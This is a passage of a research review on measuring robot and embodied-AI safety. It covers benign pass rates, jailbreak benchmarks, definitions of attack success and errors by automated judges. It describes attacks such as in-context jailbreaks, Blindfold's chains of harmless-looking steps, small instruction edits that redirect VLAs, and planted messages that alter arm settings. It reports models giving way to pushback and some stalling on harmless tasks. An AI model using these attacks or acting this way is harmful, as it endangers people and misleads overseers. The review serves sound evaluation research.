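Few published tests produce a benign pass rate. IS-Bench may come closest, with 161 household scenarios containing 388 safety risks. Software checks whether the robot takes its precautions and whether it takes them in the right order, so turning off the stove after the pan has caught fire would not count. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review, reports that current agents lack awareness of such risks as they arise. Prompting them to reason about safety made them safer but less likely to finish their tasks, which is another reason to report both numbers.

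SafeAgentBench, from 2024, has 750 tasks in AI2-THOR, a household simulator. 450 of the tasks are hazardous, covering ten types of hazard such as fire and poisoning, and 300 are safe. The agents rejected only 5–10% of the hazardous instructions, according to the review, and the highest rate of risky outcomes on detailed hazardous tasks was 69%.

Models available in 2026 look far better in RoboJailBench, where Yeke and colleagues gave five of them 590 images, each with one benign and one harmful instruction. The models rejected between 88% and 98% of the plainly stated harmful instructions and accepted between 95% and 99% of the benign ones. But they only had to give one-word verdicts, whereas an agent in SafeAgentBench has to plan and act. A model that accepts a chore may still do it unsafely, so the 95–99% acceptance rate is not a benign pass rate. Popular AI reported that models rarely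 refused openly hazardous requests when they had to control real robot arms in Robocurve's RoboHarm test.

Google DeepMind's safety reports have gradually shifted their focus from ordinary hazards towards attackers. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced ASIMOV, a set of questions about physical danger. "Semantic safety" here means common-sense safety, which depends on what objects and actions are rather than on forces and distances. The researchers also tried starting the prompt with a "constitution", a list of safety rules in ordinary language. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the report on the company's first models of that name, found that such methods improved scores and described the results as "some initial assurances" about safety.

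Its successor, ASIMOV-2.0, draws on injury records from about 100 American hospitals with emergency departments (*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, 2025). A model reads about a situation and picks the most likely injury and its severity. It also judges whether a proposed action would reduce or increase the risk. A careful robot needs this knowledge, but a model can answer such questions perfectly and still cause harm when someone gives it a disguised order. Another part of ASIMOV-2.0 tests whether models respect the physical limits in their instructions.

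*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the report on the next generation of models, also mentions work on automated adversarial testing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* lists new jailbreaks for robot models as a misuse risk. It recommends pairing the vision-language-action model with a reasoning model and with low-level controllers that prevent collisions and limit force.

In July 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures, among other things, whether a planner refuses unsafe tool calls and asks for human help when it is unsure. The company called ER 2 its safest robotics model to date on tests of following safety constraints and noticing people nearby. Neither ASIMOV-Agentic nor these tests involve a user who is trying to cause harm. ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which followed in November, includes such users, and ER 2 did markedly worse on it than the general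 model Gemini 4 Argon.

The table sorts the main tests by the instructions they contain. It leaves out ASIMOV and ASIMOV-2.0, which mostly consist of questions.

| Test | Cooperative | Openly harmful | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| IS-Bench | 161 scenarios | none | none |
| Bhamidipaty and colleagues | 6 scenarios | none | none |
| SafeAgentBench | 300 tasks | 450 tasks | none |
| RoboHarm | none | 5 tasks | none |
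| AGENTSAFE | 450 instructions | 1,350 instructions | 8,100 instructions |
| RoboJailBench | 590 instructions | 590 instructions | 4 attacks on the harmful instructions |
| ASIMOV-Jailbreak | none | none | hundreds of prompts |

### Whether benign safety predicts resistance

Nobody appears to have measured both a true benign pass rate and resistance to attack across several models. The closest study, *AGENTSAFE* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2025), compares five models on cooperative, openly harmful and jailbroken instructions in the same 45 simulated scenes. It records whether a model refused and whether the simulator carried out the model's plan, but not accidental harm during benign tasks, so completion has to substitute for the benign pass rate here.

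| Model | Benign tasks carried out | Plain requests to harm people refused | Jailbroken requests to harm people refused | Jailbroken requests of all kinds carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4V-9B | 5% | 90% | 58% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64% | 46% | 62% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 85% | 85% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 70% | 32% | 55% | 8% |
| Grok 2 Vision | 67% | 60% | 65% | 11% |

The last column is an average over requests to harm people, the surroundings and the robot itself. GPT-4o and Grok 2 Vision did equally well on benign tasks, but Grok carried out about three times as many jailbroken requests. GLM carried out the fewest harmful requests, probably because it could complete very few tasks of any kind.

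These figures need some caution, partly because the paper's text disagrees with its tables in places. For example, Liu and colleagues write that jailbreaking significantly reduced refusals, but in their tables the average refusal rate across the five models rose for all three kinds of harm. All six of their jailbreak methods also came from research on chatbots, and Zhang and colleagues had already found that chatbot jailbreaks can do worse than direct requests when the model controls a robot. The test may therefore make all five models look more resistant than they would be against an attack like RoboPAIR.

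RoboJailBench includes RoboPAIR and *BadRobot*'s three attacks, but Yeke and colleagues ran them on only one model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview. Across six image collections, the model's acceptance of benign instructions was a poor predictor of its resistance to attacks. It accepted 89% of the benign instructions for both RoboVQA and Robo2VLM, but resisted 42% of attacks on RoboVQA and 81% on Robo2VLM. On RH20T, a collection about handling objects, it accepted 97% of the benign instructions and resisted only 40% of the attacks. This variation comes from the tasks and scenes, so it can't show whether a model that is safer in ordinary use is also harder to attack.

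A model that does better on benign tasks could be either more or less resistant to attack. A model that recognises hazards should have fewer accidents and more chances to notice a harmful request, but recognition doesn't guarantee refusal. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* notes that in AGENTSAFE, even some models with strong perception rejected almost nothing. Skill at following instructions and completing plans also helps attackers as well as cooperative users. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o completed slightly more of the safe tasks than DeepSeek-V3.2 and also caused the harmful outcome more often under attack, in 48% of episodes against 42%. This result fits the idea that the same skills help attackers, but two models are too few to establish it.

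## Instructions that are harmful only because of the situation

The wording of a robot command often doesn't reveal whether the command is harmful. "Walk forward one metre and sit down" is a harmless command for a robot dog, unless the dog has a bomb on its back and is one metre from a crowd.

### Repeating a refused request without the bomb

Robey and colleagues tested this with a method they call an in-context jailbreak. They first asked the robot directly for a harmful action, such as delivering the bomb. After it refused, they asked again without the harmful details, leaving only the walking and sitting. The refused request stayed in the model's context, the text the model receives along with each new instruction.

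This worked in 35 of 35 trials on Dolphins, 32 of 35 on the Jackal and 34 of 35 on the Go2. Three of the four failures came from the Jackal's spying task. On all three systems the method did slightly better than the hand-written template, although its only trick was leaving something out. *BadRobot*'s reworded requests also describe a harmful act in innocent terms, but in that attack the model doesn't receive the harmful version first.

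Robey and colleagues conclude that robots controlled by language models are "fundamentally unaligned, even for non-adversarial inputs", whereas they regard chatbots as aligned except when attacked. Their reason is that whether a movement is harmful depends on what is around the robot.

At the start of a fresh conversation, a robot that has no information about the bomb has no basis for refusing to walk forward and sit down, and one that refused such commands just in case would be useless. In these trials, however, the model did have that information, so it had a reason to refuse. A hotel porter who had just refused to deliver a bomb would also refuse if the guest then asked him only to carry the same bag to the lobby.

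Even so, the trials do not fully support the conclusion. The speaker had just announced a plan to deliver a bomb, so it is hard to call the inputs non-adversarial, and the robots had refused most of the direct requests. The trials show that these models failed to connect a refusal with the next instruction. To find out whether robots are unsafe with ordinary users, researchers need to test ordinary instructions in situations where the robot has enough information to recognise the danger.

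### Hazards that the robot can detect

Two benchmarks from November 2026 test instructions that are harmful only because of the situation. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts 12 general-purpose models in control of a simulated arm in 91 household scenes where carrying out the instruction would cause harm. In one scene, the instruction is "Close the microwave", and a cat is in the door's path. GPT-6 Astra recognized the danger when the researchers asked about it, but when it controlled the arm, it hit the cat despite planning to keep clear of it.

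The researchers grouped the scenes by how much of the danger the original instruction reveals. The table gives averages over the 12 models. In the remaining episodes, the model failed at the task or gave up for some other reason.

| What reveals the danger | Example | Refused because of the danger | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the image | Turn on the stove | 18% | 50% |
| The words and the image together | Put the frying pan on the baby, when the pan has just come off a lit burner | 29% | 34% |
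| The words alone | Put the knife on the baby | 37% | 25% |

Ten of the 12 models rated more than 87% of the instructions as risky when they only had to answer yes or no. When the models controlled the arm, only Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon refused in more than 70% of episodes. Even these two caused harm in 42% and 37%, respectively, of the episodes where only the image showed the danger. In about half of all harmful episodes, the model's written thoughts never mentioned the victim or the hazard.

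Disguising the instruction made little difference. The original wordings led to harm in 37.5% of episodes, and three kinds of rewording did so in 35% to 41%. An attacker doesn't need to disguise an instruction if the danger comes from the situation. However, the rewordings were short, and many accidentally included the name of the object they were supposed to conceal, so a longer attack such as RoboPAIR might have had more effect. The simulator also doesn't model heat or breakage, so "harm" here means that objects reached a dangerous arrangement.

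*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) used 11 laboratory and household tasks with ordinary instructions. In one, the operator asks the robot to put anything that needs to stay cold in the fridge. One of the items is a *Salmonella* culture, and the fridge is only for reagents. The model always had the information that revealed the hazard, but Alt varied its role, from answering a chat question about an imaginary robot to controlling a simulated arm.

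Across six models, the rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the robot arm. Three open-weight models accounted for the increase, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which went from 2% to 80%. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol stayed at or below 10% in every setting, and Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31%.

Robey and colleagues' description therefore fits some current models well, but their word "fundamentally" looks too strong because other models handled most of Alt's tasks safely. GPT-6 Astra did much worse in Chang and colleagues' scenes, causing harm in 39% of episodes. This may be because several of Alt's hazards appeared in written laboratory records, while Chang and colleagues' scenes required models to notice the danger in a picture.

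### Ordinary actions that add up to harm

A sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each step is ordinary. A robot can safely light a burner or put down a box of tissues, but putting the tissues on the lit burner could start a fire. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, that this is one reason robots are harder to secure than chatbots.

*Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* describes Blindfold, an automated attack that exploits this weakness. The researchers took harmful instructions from SafeAgentBench and *BadRobot*, removed those that their household simulator didn't support, and kept 187. They compared Blindfold with *BadRobot*'s three attacks and with POEX, an attack that adds a computer-generated ending to the harmful instruction. They tried each attack once per instruction and gave every model an additional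 safeguard that checked both the instruction and the model's output.

Blindfold had a bypass rate above 80% on all eight models tested. The other attacks stayed below 55% on the four open models and below 40% on the four closed ones. Only 60% to 75% of the instructions that got through led to the intended harm in the simulator. On GPT-4o, about 72% of Blindfold's attempts both got through and led to the intended harm, compared with about 7% when the researchers entered the harmful instructions directly.

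The researchers also tried 20 harmful instructions on a real xArm 6 robot arm controlled by GPT-4o. With Blindfold, 18 passed the checks and the arm carried out 12. The arm's built-in safe mode, which limits its speed, acceleration and joint angles, stayed on throughout. The researchers used a toy in place of a person and water in place of toxic liquid, but the model's input described them as real. They also gave the model the objects' coordinates, so the test provides little evidence about whether the attack would work if the robot had to locate the objects itself.

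All eight models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026, which might detect more of these sequences. But an attack made of ordinary steps is hard to block without also blocking useful work that requires the same steps. A guardrail has to assess the result of the whole sequence, which requires information about what is in the room.

### Vision-language-action models have few refusals to break

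A jailbreak overcomes a model's refusal, so the term fits most vision-language-action models (VLAs) badly. Developers usually train VLAs to imitate demonstrations of tasks, and Chang and colleagues point out that the VLAs they tested were trained on data that contain no refusals. These models also produce only movements, so they can't decline in words. The closest they can come to refusing is to stay still.

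Chang and colleagues ran eight VLAs in the same 91 scenes. Only the original OpenVLA ever stayed still, in 4.4% of episodes. It also completed none of the safe tasks, so this was probably inability rather than caution. The VLAs caused less harm than most of the general-purpose models, but mainly because they could rarely carry out the instructions. When the researchers trained three of them on harmless demonstrations with similar objects, all three became more capable and more dangerous. The harm rate of π0.5, for instance, rose from 19% to 35%.

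In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern on a real Franka arm. They paired safe tasks with dangerous ones that need similar movements, such as handing a toy or a knife to a baby (a soft mannequin). After training only on safe tasks, the model π0 completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. Adding training examples in which the robot turned back before doing harm cut dangerous completions to 0.4% (two in 500 trials) without reducing performance on the safe tasks.

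VLAs can therefore learn to refuse, and an attack that overcame this training could reasonably be called a "jailbreak". Chen and colleagues generated the refusal examples from the same kinds of scenario as the tests, so the 0.4% may not hold for unfamiliar hazards. In simulation, the remaining failures occurred mainly in tasks whose safe and dangerous versions looked or sounded alike.

An attacker can simply ask a VLA without such training to do something harmful. The request may still fail, because instructions have little effect on some VLAs. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a model that made nearly the same movements when given a string of meaningless letters as when told to put salad dressing in a basket. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), models nearly always carried out the original task even when the instruction named a new target. Both studies suggest that the models had learned to associate a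 familiar scene with a fixed series of movements.

Later results are more mixed. Wulff (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, found that rephrasing instructions or naming absent objects had little effect on π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, but changing directional words or leaving the instruction empty had a strong effect. In *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), replacing the instruction with a random sentence made all four models less successful, while swapping a noun generally had a smaller effect.

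These experiments changed the text without searching for a change that would produce a particular movement. In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026) searched for small changes to an instruction, averaging 3.4 characters, that would make the robot do a different task of the attacker's choice. The altered text still had to read like the original and couldn't mention the attacker's goal. In one example, the instruction was to put a bowl on the stove, and the robot put it on a plate.

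The researchers counted only episodes in which the robot could do both tasks when asked plainly, so the attack made the robot choose among movements it had already learned. It succeeded in more than 90% of these episodes on seven of nine VLAs, and in 83% and 89% on the other two. A model can evidently ignore most changes to its instructions and still react strongly to a few unusual ones. The researchers also needed many trial runs on the same model in the same scene. Matching each instruction to the nearest entry on a list of approved commands cut the attack's success on π0.5 from 95% to 7%, but a robot that accepts only listed commands loses much of the appeal of being instructed in ordinary language.

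None of these redirected tasks was harmful in itself, and the attack didn't have to overcome a refusal. The attack would mainly help someone get an instruction past a person or program that reads it first.

### What a test has to specify

The instruction "close the microwave" can be safe in one kitchen and injure a cat in another, so a tester can't judge what the robot should do from the instruction alone. *SAVeS* (2026), a study of how models judge safety, therefore defines the probability that an action is safe in terms of both the instruction and the image. In the bomb example, the tester would also need to record the earlier conversation and what the robot was carrying.

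Whether an instruction is dangerous depends on both its wording and the scene. *GuardianBench* (2026) includes a living room with a scented candle and curtains, where an instruction involving the windowsill is dangerous but one involving the coffee table is safe. The 16 models tested often gave the same verdict on both instructions.

A benign test that uses only safe situations can be misleading. In *Multimodal Situational Safety*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave eight models household instructions with pictures of safe and unsafe situations. The models responded correctly in about 98% or more of the safe situations but in at most 13.4% of the unsafe ones, because they nearly always complied. These models are now old, but a tester using only the safe situations would have rated them all almost perfect.

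The effect on a benign harm rate can be written out. If P(s) is how often situation s occurs when people give a certain instruction, and h(s) is the probability that the robot then causes harm, the harm rate for that instruction is the sum over all situations:

h = P(s₁)h(s₁) + P(s₂)h(s₂) + …

Suppose a cat is in the way once in every 10,000 times that someone asks the robot to close the microwave, and the robot hits it in half of those cases. If nothing else goes wrong, the harm rate for this instruction is 0.005%. Someone who wants to hurt the cat can wait until it is in the way, or put it there, which raises the rate to 50%. The attacker uses the same words as everyone else and changes only how often the dangerous situation occurs.

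The same sentence in the same kitchen can therefore belong in both the benign set and the attack set. If the speaker hasn't noticed the cat, the instruction is cooperative, and leaving it out would make the benign pass rate look better than it is. A useful benign set would include such cases about as often as they occur in real homes, with the robot's results on them reported separately. Chang and colleagues chose their scenes to be hazardous, so the scenes can show how a robot handles danger but not how often danger arises.

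Each hazardous task also needs a harmless version, because otherwise a robot could score well by refusing everything. Alt repeated every task with the same instruction and scene but without the hazard, for example with sterile liquid in place of the *Salmonella* culture. GPT-6 Astra, one of the safest models on the hazardous tasks, left 28% of the harmless versions unfinished when it controlled the arm. Some of these failures followed a movement that the simulated robot couldn't complete, but in many laboratory tasks the GPT models stopped to ask where to pour harmless waste.

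### Malicious, careless and deceived speakers

Three people might each tell a delivery robot to take a bag to the lobby and leave it by the desk. One has packed a bomb. Another has packed a damaged battery that could catch fire, and hasn't thought about the risk. The third person's bag also contains a bomb, but they believe the bag is lost property because the stranger who packed it said so.

If the robot can't detect what is in the bag, it will treat all three cases alike, and better refusal training won't help. If it can detect the danger, it should stop in all three, without needing to identify who is malicious. The difference between the speakers matters after the robot refuses.

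A careless speaker may only need a warning, since most people would take the battery out of the bag if they were told about it. A malicious speaker already knows the danger and may reword the request, leave out the details or insist that everything is fine. A deceived speaker may also insist that everything is fine and believe it, so a robot that was good at detecting lies would still be fooled.

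Alt tested this kind of insistence with a scripted operator who pushed back up to three times whenever a model declined a hazardous task, without adding any information about the hazard. As in Robey and colleagues' in-context trials, a model that gave way had already refused the task once. The two GPT models never gave way in 1,131 episodes. When Claude Fable 5.2 controlled the robot, it followed the original instruction in only two of 220 episodes but gave way in another 54. About three quarters of all reversals came after the operator's first reply, a simple reassurance.

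Alt suggests that a robot should have rules for who may override a refusal, and that whoever overrides it might have to acknowledge the specific hazard. Requiring this would probably help with careless speakers, and it would give deceived speakers a reason to look in the bag. A malicious speaker can acknowledge the hazard and carry on, so stopping one depends on limiting who may override.

None of these experiments tested a speaker who had been deceived. The attack by Puthumanaillam and colleagues suggests one way this could happen. Someone might copy an altered instruction from a website and give it to a robot without noticing anything wrong. This differs from prompt injection because an authorised person gives the instruction.

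The hostile share is the fraction of sessions in which anyone tries to make the robot do harm. It includes sessions in which the speaker's instructions are cooperative but someone else has deceived the speaker in an attempt to cause harm. A company that estimated the hostile share by asking its users about their intentions would miss every such case.

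## What counts as a successful attack

Most studies of robot jailbreaks report an attack success rate, but they count different events as success. Suppose someone wants a household robot to pour bleach into a fish tank. The model might agree, then write a plan to find the bleach, open the bottle and empty it into the tank. If the plan uses only functions that the robot has, in an order that works, the robot can run it and the arm will move. The bleach may then reach the water or miss the tank. A researcher could declare success at any of these points.

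### Five finish lines

The table places the main studies on this scale, from the earliest finish line to the latest.

| What has to happen | Studies that use this finish line |
|---|---|
| The model does not refuse | Yeke and colleagues (the model answers "okay"); Sun and colleagues (they count refusals) |
| The model produces a harmful plan | Robey and colleagues on Dolphins; Zhang and colleagues in most tests |
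| The plan can run on the robot | Robey and colleagues on the Jackal |
| The robot moves | Robey and colleagues on the Go2; Zhang and colleagues on real arms |
| The harmful outcome occurs | Wang and colleagues; *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* |

Robey and colleagues defined success differently for each of their three systems. Dolphins only had to produce a dangerous written plan, the Jackal's planner had to issue actions through the robot's functions that amounted to the harmful task, and the Go2 had to move. Of RoboPAIR's three perfect scores, the one on Dolphins is therefore the weakest evidence of physical danger, because the plan did not have to be turned into steering. Even on the Go2, an attack could succeed without causing harm, as in the bomb task, which ended with the robot dog sitting on the floor.

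Some attacks fail at every stage. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents for physical tasks, reports that the POEX researchers found plans requiring movements the robot's body can't make, in addition to the invented functions and logical errors that spoil many chatbot jailbreaks. PAIR scored low on the Jackal because it misused the planner's functions, so it might have scored much higher if Robey and colleagues had counted only refusals as failures.

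A robot can also meet a later criterion for a successful attack without meeting an earlier one. In *BadRobot*, a robot arm apologised while moving a knife, so a tester who judged it by its speech would have counted this as a refusal.

The definition of success may even change which attack looks strongest. The next table compares acceptance by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview, averaged over the 590 images that Yeke and colleagues used, with harmful outcomes in Wang and colleagues' simulated household, where GPT-4o had no guardrail.

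| Attack | Model answers "okay" | Harm occurs in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual deception | 75% | 32% |
| RoboPAIR | 56% | 50% |
| Contextual jailbreak | 22% | 55% |
| Safety misalignment | 9% | 48% |

Conceptual deception falls from first place to last. The change in what counts as success probably explains part of this reversal. It can't explain all of it, because the models and instructions were also different, and a one-word verdict puts safety misalignment at a disadvantage. Conceptual deception's milder wording may lose the detail that made the request harmful, so that the model agrees to something that does little damage.

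*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), another survey, recommends reporting success separately at each stage. It also recommends reporting how well the robot does ordinary tasks, so that an attack doesn't look successful just because it stopped the robot from working.

### Multiplying bypass by execution

Blindfold, the attack that combines ordinary steps to cause harm, has two reported success rates. The "attack success rate" is a bypass rate, the share of attack prompts that get past the model's refusals and the added safety check. The "task success rate" is the share of those bypasses that lead to the intended physical outcome. Because it excludes blocked attempts, it can be high even for an attack that rarely gets through.

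Multiplying the two gives the share of all attempts that end in harm, because the number of bypasses cancels out:

(bypassed ÷ attempted) × (executed ÷ bypassed) = executed ÷ attempted

For the real xArm 6, this gives 18/20 × 12/18 = 12/20, or 60%.

The same calculation works for the simulator results in *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation*. The researchers ran Blindfold with and without two of its parts, one that disguises the harmful step and one that checks whether the robot can perform the sequence.

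| Version of the attack | GPT-4o: bypass × execution = harm | Phi-4: bypass × execution = harm |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful instruction | 27.4% × 26.4% = 7.2% | 29.7% × 12.2% = 3.6% |
| Blindfold without the feasibility check | 88.4% × 41.9% = 37.0% | 95.9% × 19.3% = 18.5% |
| Blindfold without the disguise | 59.8% × 80.1% = 47.9% | 61.0% × 49.2% = 30.0% |
| Full Blindfold | 93.2% × 77.6% = 72.3% | 98.1% × 46.9% = 46.0% |

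Bypass rates alone understate the importance of the feasibility check. Removing it lowers the bypass rate on GPT-4o by only about five percentage points, but the check contributes more to the harm than the disguise does. Phi-4, a small open model, also had a slightly higher bypass rate than GPT-4o, although attacks on GPT-4o ended in harm far more often.

### Clumsiness can look like safety

Phi-4 caused less harm than GPT-4o largely because it was worse at completing tasks. Blindfold found that, in general, larger and more capable models were more likely to complete the harmful task once an attack had got through.

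The ArmedAgent benchmark, from Sun and Zhang's *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), has 36 tasks in which a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs, controls a simulated robot arm. To distinguish caution from inability, Sun and Zhang gave every episode one of three labels. An episode was an attack success if the scene reached an unsafe state, a refusal if the model declined or asked for confirmation before that happened, and a failed attempt if the model tried to do the task and couldn't.

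None of the three models tested refused anything. GPT-6 Astra reached the unsafe state in 72% of episodes at low reasoning effort, 75% at medium and 94% at high. Since it never refused, the increase came entirely from doing the tasks better. A test that recorded only harmful outcomes would have rated the low setting as safer, even though the model was only less able to complete the tasks and no more likely to refuse them. These percentages come from small samples, with 26 of 36 episodes reaching the unsafe state at low effort and 33 of 35 at high.

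The overall rate also includes events that most people wouldn't call attacks and others that involve no movement. In roughly half of the tasks, a well-meaning user overlooks a hazard, such as a wet cloth near electronics. In some of the others, a planted message leads the agent to change the arm's settings, for example by cutting a joint's permitted rotation from 320 degrees to 40. Sun and Zhang counted these as successes as soon as the settings file changed.

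Incompetence can therefore hide danger, and hazard success rates may rise as models improve even if the models become no more willing to cause harm. A tester can roughly estimate the hidden danger by using the completion rate on safe tasks as a measure of skill. In Wang and colleagues' simulator, the unguarded GPT-4o completed 65% of the safe tasks, and attacks led to harm in 48% of episodes. If the harmful tasks were about as hard as the safe ones, GPT-4o must have complied with about 74% of the attacks (48/65). An equally willing model that never failed at a task would cause harm in about 74% of episodes.

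This estimate is crude because the two sets contain different tasks. Comparing matched pairs of safe and dangerous tasks gives a better one. In *HazardArena*, the vision-language-action model π0 was nearly as good at dangerous tasks as at safe ones that needed similar movements, so its failures on the dangerous tasks are very weak evidence of caution.

More capable models don't always cause more harm, because they may also notice more hazards. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that on RoboRisk, a set of 92 simulated tasks, GPT-6 Astra had a harm rate of 11% without added protection, while GPT-6 Luna, from the same series, had a rate of 61%. Whether more capable models make robots safer on a given test depends on how much of the harm comes from misunderstanding and how much from obedience. Reporting refusals, failed attempts and harmful outcomes separately would let readers see which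 of these has changed.

### People, language models and simulators as judges

Once researchers have defined success, a person or a program has to decide whether each attack meets the definition. Two experts checked every jailbreak in the RoboPAIR study. For ArmedAgent, annotators watched a video of each episode and looked at the final state of the scene, and in RoboRisk a person reviews every run. People can spot harm that nobody anticipated, such as a robot knocking over a lamp while completing a safe task. But they are slow and may disagree about whether scissors left near the edge of a table count as a hazard.

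Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 label the transcripts of their simulated trials, which included trials of two other Claude models. Language models sometimes favour their own output, so this choice of judge could have biased the labels. The refusal rate in simulation was 19%, which is mildly reassuring because it is close to the 18% on the real robot, where the labels came from transcripts and video.

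*When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that misleading log messages shown next to video frames can sway a vision model's judgment of a robot's progress on its task. It reports finding no study that tests such a judge against text placed in the scene. A sign in a room might therefore deceive the robot and then the judge assessing what the robot did.

In a simulator, software can compare the final position and condition of every object with a list of conditions that define the harm. Wang and colleagues did this for tasks that came with such a list. For the rest, they used GPT-4o to compare the robot's actions with a reference plan and judge whether the harm had occurred. Checking the simulator's state is exact and repeatable, but it detects only the harms someone has specified. If the list requires a phone to be inside a running microwave, the check records no harm when the robot drops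 the phone and breaks it.

### How judging errors change the result

A judge that is usually right can still produce a badly wrong rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect. Let a be the true attack success rate. The judge's true positive rate, TPR, is the share of real successes that it marks as successes. Its false positive rate, FPR, is the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. Then:

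expected measured rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Suppose that 2% of attacks succeed, and that the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. Out of 1,000 attacks, 20 succeed, and the judge correctly flags 18 of them. It also wrongly flags 98 of the 980 failures. The measured success rate is therefore 11.6%, almost six times the true rate, and most of the 116 reported successes are false positives.

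When attacks usually succeed, the judge's errors lower the measured success rate instead of raising it. With the same judge and a true rate of 90%, the measured rate would be 82%. A poor judge therefore makes robust and vulnerable robots look more alike than they are.

Researchers who know the judge's error rates can undo the distortion:

a = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

This recovers the 2% in the example, but when successes are rare, a small error in the false positive rate changes the result a lot. If the researchers estimated the false positive rate at 9% instead of 10%, they would calculate a true rate of 3.2%. If they estimated it at 11%, they would get 0.8%. To correct a low rate, they need to check the judge against careful human decisions on many failed attacks.

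This problem affects benign tests even more because harm is rarer in them. If a robot causes harm on 0.1% of cooperative instructions and the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs, the measured harm rate will be about 1.1%. Running more trials makes that estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error. A judge that overlooks harm can instead make a poor benign pass rate look good.

A comparison between robots can also be unfair even when they share a judge whose overall accuracy is known, because the judge may make different errors on each. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems both succeed 50% of the time and the judge classifies 80% of the answers from each correctly. Its errors lean towards "success" on one system and "failure" on the other, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. In an earlier study of chatbots, two automated judges often misclassified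 a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

### What 35 out of 35 supports

The lower limit of about 90% on RoboPAIR's true success rate comes from an exact 95% confidence interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. If the trials are independent and the true rate is p, the probability of 35 successes in a row is p³⁵. The limit is the value of p that makes this probability 0.025.

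But if all five repeats of an action always came out the same way, the study would really contain only seven independent results for each system. The equation becomes p⁷ = 0.025, and the lower bound drops to about 59%. (One-sided bounds, which put the whole 5% on the low side, would be 92% and 65%.)

The repeats probably fell somewhere between these extremes. On the Jackal, the hand-written template and PAIR each gave identical results on all five repeats of every action. PAIR was less consistent on the Go2, where it succeeded in two of five bomb trials, one of five emergency exit trials and four of five collision trials. Statisticians often adjust for such clustering by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats and ρ measures how strongly they agree, from 0 to 1. With ρ at 0.5, the 35 trials count as about 12 independent ones, and the lower bound is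 about 73%. ρ can't be estimated from RoboPAIR's own results because every trial succeeded, which leaves no variation to analyse.

Large trial counts can conceal the same problem. Sun and colleagues ran 612 real-arm trials, but these covered only five tasks with one wording each. The models refused 70 of 118 trials with the baby doll and none of 120 with the toaster. Without the doll trials, the overall refusal rate would have been about 8% instead of 18%. Another thousand trials on the same tasks would reveal almost nothing about how often these models refuse dangerous requests in general.

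Some published error margins also understate the uncertainty. Yeke and colleagues report a standard error of about four percentage points for RoboPAIR's 81% success rate on their own set of 90 images, which means a 95% interval of roughly 73% to 89%. But where an attack succeeded on all 100 images in a collection, they report a standard error of zero. The usual formula gives zero whenever every trial has the same result, while the exact method gives a 95% interval with a lower bound of 96%.

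### Proof that an attack exists, and how often it works

These calculations matter little if the aim is only to prove that an attack is possible. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish measuring a rate from using an attack as an "existence proof", which needs only one success. When Robey and colleagues got the Go2 to switch off its own obstacle avoidance, they gave Unitree a fault to fix, even if the attack works only one time in fifty. A person should check that the success is real, but the goal doesn't have to be typical.

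Sun and Zhang ran five tasks once each on a real robot arm controlled by GPT-6 Astra, and all five runs ended in the harmful outcome. The arm drew a Nazi flag, an obscene figure and a line of profanity on a whiteboard, and it got a bare memory module wet in two different ways. Sun and Zhang treat these runs as evidence that the risk is real, not as an estimate of how often it arises, which seems right. They describe the instruction for one run both as carrying a cup of water past the module and as pouring the water onto it, so it is unclear whether the robot overlooked a hazard or followed an instruction to wet the module.

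Failing to find a working attack proves much less than finding one. If a company tries 500 attacks and none works, someone else may still know one that does.

To estimate how often attacks work, researchers need to define the range of harmful goals they want to draw conclusions about. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers state this range, what counts as success, and the conditions of the attack, including how many tries the attacker gets. The goals they test should then represent that range. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten chatbot prompts from another team's set that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. Answering would clearly have broken the rules in only one case, and in two it clearly wouldn't have.

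Robot studies have similar problems. In ArmedAgent, swearing on a whiteboard adds as much to the attack success rate as starting a fire. GPT-4-turbo's average on Zhang and colleagues' direct requests was 25%, and it would have been 79% if they had tested only sabotage. Both figures are accurate, but they cover different sets of requests.

None of these studies appears to have drawn its goals at random from a record of what hostile people ask robots to do, so their rates describe the lists that researchers put together. A manufacturer can still use such a list to compare two versions of its own robot, as long as the goals, the definition of success and the number of tries stay the same and someone checks that the judge makes the same mistakes on both versions.

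## What the attacker knows and how many tries it gets

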